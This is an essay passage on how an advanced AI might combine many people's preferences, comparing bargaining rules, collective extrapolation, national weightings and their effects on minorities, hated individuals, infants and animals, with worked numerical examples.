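The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group's choices meet the usual standards for rational choice under risk, and the group agrees with its members whenever they all agree, it must act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. But as Treutlein explained in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the theorem doesn't determine the weights or how to compare one person's utility with another's.

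A common suggestion is to set each person's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1. Suppose Mara wants a field to become a park and Jon wants a road there. On their own scales, Mara values the park at 10 and the road at 0, while Jon values the park at 0 and the road at 6. After rescaling, each gains 1 from getting their way, so the two options tie.

Suppose a flood is also possible, though nobody would choose it. It is no worse than the road for Mara, but Jon dreads it and values it at −54. His scale now runs from −54 to 6, so the road is worth only 0.1 more to him than the park. Mara's scale hasn't changed, so Jon's dread of the flood makes the park win easily over the road he wanted.

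Nash's rule avoids this problem. Suppose the field stays empty if there is no deal, and each person values that at 0. Under Nash's rule, they toss a coin between the park and the road. Adding the flood doesn't change that, because the rule compares each person's gain only with their own other possible gains.

But sometimes people want to compare how much each person stands to gain. Suppose there is one dose of painkiller, and Mara has just had surgery while Jon has a mild headache. Each would get nothing without a deal and cares only about their own pain. Most people would give the dose to Mara, but Nash's rule gives each of them a 50% chance of getting it, because the formula can't represent that her pain is worse.

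An AI that could read brains might compare the two pains much better than people can. It would have more trouble comparing Mara's religious conviction with Jon's love of chess, or a calm belief with a passionate one. A design that adds up wishes has to make all of these comparisons, and any mistake gives some people too much weight and others too little. Bargaining can avoid these mistakes, but it treats great and trivial needs alike unless the people with the trivial needs care about the difference.

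### Influence in a shared conversation

When people reflect together, they affect one another's wishes before the AI adds those wishes up. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of how a group might reach agreement this way. Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't use DeGroot's model, but the model illustrates how a conversation can give each person a weight.

Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess each rate a proposal from 0 to 10. In every round, each person replaces their rating with a weighted average of the three current ratings. Each row here shows how much one person trusts each person's opinion, including their own.

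| | Trust in Ruth | Trust in Sam | Trust in Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sam | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Tess | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If Ruth starts at 9, Sam at 3 and Tess at 0, their ratings change as follows.

| Round | Ruth | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 5.94 | 5.46 |
| Eventually | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Their starting ratings average 4, but they agree on 6.5 because Ruth's starting rating has two thirds of the influence on the result, and Sam's and Tess's have a sixth each. In each round, Ruth keeps 0.8 of her share, s, and picks up 0.4 of the others' shares, so s = 0.8s + 0.4(1 − s), which gives s = 2/3.

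Ruth has this much influence partly because the others trust her and partly because she is stubborn. If she gave her own opinion a weight of 0.4 and split the rest evenly between Sam and Tess, her share would fall to 40%. If she gave it 0.98, her share would rise to about 95%. An equal vote at the end wouldn't reveal any of this, because all three would vote for 6.5.

Unequal influence can be good if Ruth knows more than the others. But if extrapolation has already given everyone the same facts, her remaining influence may come from better reasoning, or from charm, fame or obstinacy. Yudkowsky's condition that people should want the influences on them would remove some of the influence that doesn't come from better reasoning, but it might not remove enough, because people often enjoy being charmed.

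DeGroot's model leaves out much of what matters in a discussion, because trust never changes, nobody produces a new argument, and each person's opinion is a single number. In experiments with groups of three, the person whose opinion was in the middle had the most influence, so influence depends on what the others think as well as on trust. An AI could measure Ruth's influence more directly by rerunning the extrapolation with a slightly different starting opinion for her and checking how much the verdict changes.

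The AI could then reduce Ruth's influence to a third if the designers wanted that. But they would have to decide how much influence she deserves, so they would be setting weights by hand, as in a bargain. They would also have to distort the conversation, perhaps by making Sam doubt an argument of hers that had convinced him.

Extrapolating people separately prevents Ruth from influencing the others during the extrapolation, so the bargain would start from their ratings of 9, 3 and 0. But it can't undo her earlier influence. If she had spent twenty years running the only newspaper in town, Sam and Tess might already agree with her when the AI arrives, so two extra parties would bargain for what she wants.

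### Shares for nations

Governments are more likely than eight billion individuals to negotiate an agreement about AI, so the parties to a bargain might be nations. Their weights could be equal, or proportional to population or power. The following shares are approximate. They cover the 193 members of the United Nations and use national income as a proxy for power.

| | One share per state | By population | By national income |
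|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.5% | 18% | 4% |
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 26% |
| Tuvalu | 0.5% | 0.0001% | Less than 0.0001% |

If each state gets one share, Tuvalu's population of about 10,000 has as much weight as India's 1.4 billion, so each Tuvaluan has the weight of more than 100,000 Indians. Weighting by population gives individuals equal weight if each government represents its people fairly. Weighting by income mostly favours rich countries, but they may refuse to join on any other terms.

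The American states had a similar dispute when they wrote their constitution. Small states such as Delaware wanted equal representation, and large ones wanted seats in proportion to population. They created one chamber on each principle and required both to approve a law. Nations could likewise accept only outcomes that pass under both equal and population-based weights. But each extra requirement gives someone another chance to block a deal, which makes the fallback more important.

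### Splitting, merging and copying

If each party gets one share, how people group themselves affects how much each person gets. Suppose three people are dividing a cake, each values every slice equally, and they get nothing unless they all agree. Nash's rule gives each of them a third. If two of them bargain as a single party, the rule gives that party half, so each of the two gets a quarter, less than if they had bargained separately.

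Harsanyi called this the joint-bargaining paradox, because people usually expect a group to be stronger than its members. Three separate people have three vetoes, and the two who merge give one up. But workers who form a union do gain, because together they can do something that they couldn't do alone. If the pair in the example could bake 0.8 of a cake without the third person, their joint fallback would be 0.8, and Nash's rule would give them 0.9, or 0.45 each.

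Weighting by population solves the problem for nations. If the merged pair has a weight of two thirds, it gets two thirds of the cake, and each member has a third again. If every country gets an equal share instead, countries have a reason to divide. If each of the fifty American states became a separate party, their combined share would rise from 0.5% to about 21%. In 1945, the Soviet Union got three seats in the UN General Assembly by having Ukraine and Belarus admitted as separate members.

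Counting individuals removes the reason for countries to split up, but creates a similar problem if people can copy themselves. If software could run copies of a person's mind (uploads) and every copy got a full share, someone who made eight billion copies of herself would control about half the outcome. Parents can also increase their family's share by having children, but much more slowly, and their children may disagree with them.

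*After Alignment*, by Dearnaley and Herd, discusses an ethical system that gives uploads one vote per original human and gives animals and AIs no vote. The rule for uploads stops anyone from gaining influence by copying themselves, and could let two people who merged into one mind keep two votes. It is harder to defend once copies have lived separate lives. If a hundred copies of one woman spend a century in different places, they may have little in common except their childhood, but each would have only a hundredth of a vote.

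Kosoy's proposal avoids part of the problem by counting only people who are alive when the AI launches, so copies made later don't count separately. But if copying were possible before the launch and people knew the launch date, they would have a reason to make as many copies as they could by then, unless the AI also grouped copies by their original.

If a woman copies herself and all the copies want the same telescope, its budget increases under Nash's bargaining rule but not under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. If each copy wants its own galaxy, copying increases their combined share under both rules. In the collective design, copies could also dominate the conversation, since other people would keep hearing the same opinion from one copy after another.

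### Representing peoples or persons

In *The Law of Peoples*, published as an essay in 1993 and as a book in 1999, John Rawls considered which of these parties should be represented. He imagined a meeting at which representatives of different peoples choose rules for dealing with one another. They don't know the size of their territory or population, or how strong they are, so nobody can demand more weight for being powerful.

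Rawls thought representatives of peoples would agree that peoples are free and equal, should keep their treaties, and may fight only in self-defence or in response to grave violations of human rights. Better-off peoples would have a duty to help societies too poor to sustain decent institutions, but would not have to keep reducing inequality between peoples once those societies could sustain them.

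Thomas Pogge replied to the essay in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994). He had already argued for a single worldwide meeting where representatives speak for individuals, none of whom know which country they will live in. People at such a meeting would have much more reason to worry about being born poor. Pogge also argued that the representatives of peoples would want limits on inequality, because inequality affects their members' lives and their bargaining power. He proposed a tax on the natural resources each people uses, with the money going to the world's poor.

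The weights also depend on whom the representatives speak for. Someone who doesn't know which person they will be has about an 18% chance of being Indian and about one chance in 800,000 of being Tuvaluan, so they would want India to have far more weight than Tuvalu. A representative who speaks for a people as a whole doesn't have this reason to favor India, and might care more about keeping a small people's language and institutions alive.

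Pogge pointed out that it isn't clear what a people is, and that national borders often don't match the groups that consider themselves peoples. An AI that gave shares to peoples would have to decide whether the Kurds get a share, and whether someone with two nationalities counts twice. If the parties were individuals, it wouldn't have to settle these questions. People who cared about a nation could still use their own shares to preserve it, although the members of a small nation would have few shares between them.

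### Agreements made before anyone knows who will lead

Real governments know how strong they are now, but may not know which of them will be strongest once AI is much more advanced. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers whether the United States and China could use this uncertainty to agree on how to share future resources.

In its example, two countries each control 10 units of resources. Unless they make a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1, and each country thinks it has an even chance of winning. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so a rise from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000.

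On that scale, 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000, so a guaranteed 100 units would be just as good as the gamble. An equal split would guarantee each country 5,000 units, so both would gain a lot from a deal. The split would be better for both than the gamble as long as each had between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning.

Bargaining wouldn't necessarily produce an equal split, though. Applying Nash's rule with equal weights to the same figures gives the following results.

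| Leader's chance of winning | What the gamble is worth to the leader | What it is worth to the rival | Leader's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 69% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 88% |

The formula gives the countries equal weights, but each country's share is close to its chance of winning, because the fallback if they make no deal depends on their power. The deal still helps the weaker country, which trades a small chance of getting everything for a guaranteed share. It also helps anyone who fears a single ruler. Forethought argues that even two independent systems would allow comparison, competition and moral trade.

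The other 191 countries take no part in the bargaining in this example. If one power would otherwise have taken everything, the deal might not make them worse off. But they would have no claim to any of the 10,000 units, while weighting by population would give them about four fifths. Rawls's representatives can't exclude anyone like this, because they don't know which people they speak for.

The longer the parties wait to make a deal, the less they can expect to gain from it, because evidence about who is ahead moves the odds away from even. Once one side knows it will win, it has no selfish reason to share.

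For the same reason, the eventual leader would be tempted to break an early deal. The two powers could grow in step, watch each other and punish small violations, as long as no single violation could be decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences so that each side remained vulnerable to the other. The powers could also build AI systems that enforce the terms against their own makers, or create a joint force to enforce them. None of these methods has been tried at such high stakes, and a country might develop the decisive technology in secret. Forethought is fairly unsure whether a deal could hold, but more hopeful than not.

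A shorter agreement would be less risky to sign. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent would become. But if two powers know they will renegotiate in twenty years, they may race to be stronger by then, and the new terms would favor whichever one had gained a lead.

Individuals could make early deals too, to gain weight in the futures where they most want it. In another of the essay's examples, Ava would care much more than Ben about having resources if there turn out to be objective moral facts. They could agree that he will give her resources if an AI they both trust concludes that such facts exist, and that she will give him resources if it concludes they don't. Their weights would then depend on a question that neither could settle when they made the deal.

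People who make such deals must do so before they have had time to reflect, and may give away something whose value they don't yet understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. To limit the damage from similar mistakes, Forethought suggests capping the share of their future resources that people can commit, perhaps at 10%, or letting a later AI cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

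Extrapolation makes this problem harder for nations. Today's governments would set the weights based on what they know now, and their citizens' extrapolated wishes would have to work within those weights. If the citizens of both countries would want to include the rest of the world once they knew more, they could still give away part of their shares. But if the agreement forbids that, or if one country would do it only together with the other, they would first have to renegotiate.

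## What happens to minorities under each design?

If two great powers divide the future between them, everyone else depends on their goodwill. A minority can also end up depending on others' goodwill under a rule that counts every person, because the rule can count the minority's wishes and still give it nothing.

### When most people want something cruel

Under Yudkowsky's provisional rules for the collective design, a few strong objections can offset many weak preferences, which helps a minority whose opponents don't care much. But a bloc of 80% might still disenfranchise the other 20%, or have the AI ensure that the 20% grow up to be as selfish as the majority.

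He doesn't expect selfish people to vote for their own misery, but they might support a rule that lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Only voters who care about fairness would lose anything under the rule, so it would pass. He guesses that most people do want to be better than they are, but calls his own reasoning on this worthless. Kindness may seem more common than it is because people like to retell stories about it.

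A majority with only a weak preference can do terrible harm to a minority. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) considers an AI that follows the Condorcet criterion from voting theory, under which an option wins if it would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option beats all the others, so the AI carries it out. In ordinary politics, a majority that cared so little would drop the idea because persecuting half the country risks a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI removes that risk.

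Yudkowsky's coherence rules would probably block a measure that 51% favor and 49% oppose if the 49% would object far more strongly than the 51% would approve. But a side that wins strongly enough can replace those rules.

### Why Yudkowsky left rights out

The obvious safeguard is a list of rights that no majority can remove. Christian Rovner, the reader who objected to majority coercion, was uneasy that the design didn't rule it out. Yudkowsky replied that an AI has nowhere to look up which rights are inalienable. Rovner is convinced that some things are wrong no matter what anyone thinks, but that conviction exists only in his mind and the minds of people who agree with him. If most extrapolated people don't share it, the majority may override it.

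The programmers could write the right into the design anyway, but Yudkowsky regards that as taking over the world. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers strongly advising him against writing in his list, just as he would advise them against writing in theirs. Adjusting the design until it gave the answers he considers right would also make it more complicated, and might forbid something that made more sense than he realised. He concedes that this leaves him in an awkward position, because whatever rights humanity adopts, the majority will say afterwards that he should never have put them to a vote.

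He would allow an off switch. A "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, could look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers could try another starting point, such as an idealised human with an initial push towards altruism. He would give them about three attempts, because people who keep trying until they like the result are choosing it themselves.

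Yudkowsky's test seems to support at least a right not to be expelled, though. He includes all of humanity because neither he nor the terrorists could persuade the other to include only one side. Neither knows who would be in the majority after extrapolation, so each has a reason to advise the other to forbid the majority from expelling anyone. Such a rule would be hard to undo if it turned out to be a mistake, but an expulsion would be hard to undo too.

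### A veto for the people who built it

Arbital gives the project's contributors a veto in case most people's extrapolated wishes are dreadful. In its example, 90% of people want a world where they have rights themselves but may create artificial people and hurt them. This majority would gain so much from ruling private empires that it would win even in a parliament where the minority spent its influence on this one question.

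Arbital argues that the usual reasons for sharing power with everyone fail here. Being fair to the 90% would mean being unfair to the artificial people. The 90% didn't help to build the AI, so excluding them wouldn't betray the contributors' supporters. The contributors also couldn't justify including them as deferring to wiser judgment, since they would reject the result even after thinking it through completely.

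If the contributors reject the first result, the AI tries again without the parts of people that would disregard others if given unchecked power, and the contributors vote again. They can't edit either result. Arbital defends leaving those parts out as a kind of poetic justice. Suppose Alice, who contributed nothing, demands that the AI include the part of her that would seize power and disregard everyone else. The contributors can answer that if disregarding others is acceptable, they may disregard that part of Alice.

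The check mainly protects the contributors, a small minority of humanity, from a future they would regret having built. Other minorities benefit only if the contributors care about them. Two religious communities might each make up 2% of humanity. If one includes a third of the project's engineers and donors and the other includes none, the first has much more protection, although neither deserves it more.

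The second attempt also favours people who are already considerate. This comes close to giving wiser and kinder people more weight, which Yudkowsky rejected in 2004. He strongly disliked the idea because it smacked of disenfranchisement. Arbital's version removes parts of people instead of whole people, but an entirely selfish person would have nothing left. It also might not remove a well-meaning persecutor, because a missionary who would force the villagers in the valley to change their ways for their own good does care about their welfare.

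### A million people who hate one person

A bargain guarantees each party at least its disagreement point, but that may protect them little. In Kosoy's proposal, a life barely better than death meets the guarantee. She worried about this outcome for famous people whom millions of others would like to hurt.

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how Nash's rule could fail such a person. Suppose a million people have good lives and each would gain 0.001% more if the AI ruined the life of one woman they hate. The product of their gains would rise by a factor of

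1.00001^1,000,000 ≈ 22,000

The Nash product therefore rises unless her gain over death falls by a factor of more than about 22,000. If the AI left her with a thousandth of her original gain, the product would still be 22 times as large as before.

The AI could also hold a lottery over whether to ruin her life. Suppose a good life is worth 1 to everyone, and a ruined life is worth almost nothing to her. Nash's rule then chooses the probability of ruin, p, that gives the largest value of

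1,000,000 × ln(1 + 0.00001p) + ln(1 − p)

The answer is 90%. With fewer people against her, she would be safer.

| People who hate her | Rise in the product of their gains if the AI certainly ruins her | Chance of ruin under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.1 times | 0% |
| 100,000 | 2.7 times | 0% |
| 200,000 | 7.4 times | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 22,000 times | 90% |
| 10,000,000 | About 10⁴³ times | 99% |

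Adding up everyone's utilities on this scale would be even worse for her. The million people would gain 10 in total, ten times what her life is worth to her, so the AI would certainly ruin it. It might also treat her worse than death, which Nash's rule never does.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule protects her much better, because it gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain. If the AI leaves her alone, the people who hate her already get 99.999% of their largest possible gain. Equalising the fractions gives her a chance of ruin of about one in 100,000, however many people hate her.

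But Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule protects her only against large numbers of people, not against intense hatred. In the earlier example of Hal, who hates Vera, Nash's rule gave Vera a 43% chance of misery, and theirs would give her 47%. If twelve people felt as Hal does, Nash's rule would make her misery certain, while under theirs the chance would stay at 47%. Kosoy's first round of bargaining deals with both dangers by ignoring what people want others to experience.

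### One person who holds everyone back

The feature that protects a hated person also gives power to someone with extreme wishes. Suppose one person wants as many stars as possible left untouched, and eight billion others want as many as possible settled. Nash's rule leaves about one star in eight billion untouched. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule leaves half untouched, because that gives everyone 50% of what they want.

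Someone who insisted on getting every star could block any agreement. Kosoy first proposed filtering out such people but, as a commenter had warned, a filter for unusual views could remove the people who had thought hardest. Such a filter might have removed the abolitionists in a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery.

Conversely, the commenter worried that if the AI accommodated every odd moral view, most people might lose so much of what they valued that they would refuse to support the project. Kosoy answered that bargaining favours large groups over small ones. That is true of Nash's rule in this example, but under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which she prefers, the person who loves untouched stars still gets half of them.

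Instead of judging whose views are strange, the AI could remove as few people as necessary to make an agreement possible. This rule could remove the person who most needs a veto, even though it sounds more neutral. Suppose a million people would rather die than let the hated woman live well, and she would rather die than live as they want her to. An agreement would require removing either her or the million, so the AI would remove her.

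Kosoy's two-round procedure makes filtering less necessary, though she would still treat a few outliers' wishes differently. Whoever decides who counts as an outlier has a power much like that of the contributors in Arbital's check.

### Should each person have a say over wishes about her?

Cederborg's 2025 essay argues that these failures have a common cause. A very capable AI would find ways around most obstacles, so what happens to an ordinary person depends mostly on the AI's goals for her. If it takes its goals from billions of people, it will adopt wishes about her, and she will have almost no influence over which ones. Cederborg concludes that a safe design must give each person meaningful influence over which wishes about her the AI adopts, though he thinks this alone is not sufficient for safety.

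To show that no AI serving a group can meet this condition, he imagines a man called Dave who cracks his knuckles and wants to keep enjoying it. Everyone else wants him to stop enjoying it. They all feel equally strongly, agree about everything else, and have no views about personal autonomy. The AI could change Dave without side effects. If it leaves him alone, it isn't doing what the group wants. If it changes him, he has no meaningful influence over a wish that concerns him.

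Cederborg thinks people miss this because they imagine that humanity already has a will, which would object if the AI hurt someone. An individual can object to a bad extrapolation of his wishes, but a group has no single position until someone chooses a rule for settling its disagreements. Even extrapolating something correctly can be bad for its parts. For example, an AI that serves a man well will let all his cells die if he wants to move his mind into a computer and leave his body behind.

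Different rules for combining wishes also endanger different people. One rule rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of spread, and then picks the option with the largest total. Cederborg points out that under this rule, one man who wants exactly one outcome and considers all others equally worthless could outvote billions.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the AI has N options, and an ordinary person likes half of them and dislikes the rest. After rescaling, the gap between a good and a bad option is 2 for that person, but about √N for the single-minded man. He outweighs eight billion opponents once √N is more than 16 billion, which means N is more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰. An AI choosing how to arrange the whole world would have far more options than that.

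Limiting the AI to actions that make nobody worse off doesn't solve the problem. Cederborg argues that among billions of people, every possible action, including doing nothing, makes someone worse off, so the AI would have no permitted options. If "worse off" instead means worse off than dead, many options remain, but the limit then gives the hated woman very little protection.

A commenter in an earlier exchange gave the best reply, arguing that humanity's volition need not put the group above its members. A single goal can require different things in different places, so each person's values could count most within their own boundaries, as they do now in homes and on private property. The commenter also saw every current definition of CEV as a rough stand-in for something better, so a flaw in one version wouldn't show that the idea was wrong.

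Cederborg answered that treating people differently isn't the same as giving them influence. In his example of the fanatics, the AI treats everyone individually by designing a separate torment for each heretic. And if the design guarantees boundaries from the start, it already departs from simply doing what the group wants, which is the change he is asking for.

The reply is stronger if extrapolated people would choose such boundaries themselves. Dave's neighbours have no views about autonomy, but most real people do and might well leave him alone. Cederborg's argument therefore shows that a group's AI can't guarantee anyone's safety. It doesn't establish his further claim that an individual has no reason to expect help rather than harm. Most people have friends and relatives among those billions, and most strangers presumably wish them no harm. The size of the danger depends on how common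 cruel wishes would be after extrapolation, which nobody knows.

His condition also requires a way to decide whom each wish concerns. A wish to free Omar from Nora's armed guards also concerns Nora. If she could block it, the guards would stay, and if she had less influence than that, someone would have to decide how much.

Designers could also keep a collective rule but limit how much it can hurt anyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives methods of aligning an AI that maximise total welfare subject to limits on harm to individuals or groups. It illustrates them with real people's preferences about matters such as allocating kidneys and distributing donated food. Such a limit could save the hated woman. But someone has to decide what counts as harm and how much is too much, and Yudkowsky didn't trust himself to write such rules.

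### Infants, animals and minds that don't exist yet

Infants may be the best argument for letting other people's wishes override an individual's. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult human, since that plan comes from its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might make it far more capable without making it human, producing what he calls a "super-infant". People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might similarly not wish for what others would call rescue.

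In the collective design, the wishes of parents and everyone else would count alongside those of babies. Humanity might require every child to reach something like the mind of an 18-year-old before choosing what to become. Yudkowsky allows that a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with super-infants, and the majority could then let them develop as they wished. But taking babies off the path to becoming human seems to him like following a philosophy to a disastrous conclusion.

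In a bargain, an infant could lose out by being too easy to please. If a baby wants only warmth and milk, the AI can give it 100% of its largest possible gain using almost no resources. Neither bargaining rule then gives the AI a reason to educate the child, unless its parents bargain for that.

Neither design represents animals directly. Someone who cares about animals might think it unjust to have to spend influence on protecting them, when the programmers could have built the protection in. Arbital replies that the programmers have no particular reason to prefer that person's idea of justice to anyone else's. This may be a fair way to settle a dispute between humans, but it leaves animals with no protection unless some human cares about them.

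Artificial minds created later are in an even weaker position, because they don't exist when people vote or bargain and nobody needs their consent. Kosoy thought it could be bad if owners of private utopias created people to lord over, but that this would still be better than a universe of paperclips. Arbital's check might protect such people better, since the contributors could reject a future that allowed them to be treated this way.

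Future people also rely on people alive now. The collective design could add them in a later round, but Kosoy's design has only one bargain, so it would have to provide for them from the start.

### Minorities inside a nation

If the parties are nations, a minority can go unrepresented even if no one means to exclude it. Suppose the world has ten countries with equal populations, and one minority makes up a tenth of each. If every country's position follows its majority, the minority has no representative, even though it is as large as a whole country's population. It would have one seat in ten if its members all lived in one country, and a tenth of the weight if everyone bargained as an individual.

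Averages can hide losses to minorities. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies how well an AI can serve several groups of users at once, and proves guarantees for each group that weaken as its members disagree more. It measures disagreement as the gap between the group's average utility if each member could have their own favourite option and its average utility under the best single policy for all of them.

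Suppose 90 citizens want one national language and 10 want another, and each gets 1 from their own choice and 0 from the other. The average is 1 if everyone gets their own choice and 0.9 if everyone gets the majority's, so the gap is 0.1. By this measure the nation seems close to agreement, although ten people get nothing. The result applies to each group separately and allows groups to overlap, so the designers could also name the ten as a group. That group's gap is zero, because its members all want the same language. In a bargain, the equivalent would be giving the ten their own seat.

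Kosoy's procedure would make it harder for outsiders to help minorities if the AI applied it to nations. In the first round, a country that wanted its neighbour to stop persecuting a minority would count as already satisfied. In the second round, it could offer the neighbour something in return for treating the minority better, but the neighbour could refuse.

### One village under each design

The villager who wants her valley free of machines could fare very differently under the two designs. Suppose four neighbours agree with her. On a scale where 0 is death, each of the five values life in the valley at 10 without machines and 4 with them. Everyone else values their own life at 9.9, and would value it at 10 if the five lived among machines like other people.

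Under Nash's rule, with death as the fallback, the valley stays free of machines until there are about 300 outsiders. Above that number, the chance that the villagers must accept machines grows, reaching certainty at about 750 outsiders. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the chance of machines is small and doesn't depend on the number of outsiders.

The table compares five villagers in a population of 100 with five in a population of 100,000, on the assumption that the villagers keep their views. Under the collective design, they might change their minds while reflecting with everyone else.

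| Design | Five villagers in 100 | Five villagers in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Collective, with the provisional coherence rules | Unclear, because a few strong objections oppose many mild wishes; if the AI does nothing, whoever owns the valley decides | Probably machines |
| Collective, after the majority rewrites the rules | Machines, if the majority wants them | Machines, if the majority wants them |
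| Collective, with Arbital's check | No extra protection unless the contributors find the whole result unacceptable | The same |
| Nash's rule | No machines | Machines |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule | About a 2% chance of machines | About a 2% chance of machines |
| Kosoy's two rounds | No machines unless the villagers agree to a trade | The same |
| Moral parliament with a real lottery | No machines if the villagers can offer each outsider something worth about 0.1 | The same |
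| Moral parliament with majority rule | Machines | Machines |
| Division of resources | No machines if the valley is in the villagers' share | The same |
| Bargain between nations, with the villagers outvoted in theirs | Machines | Machines |
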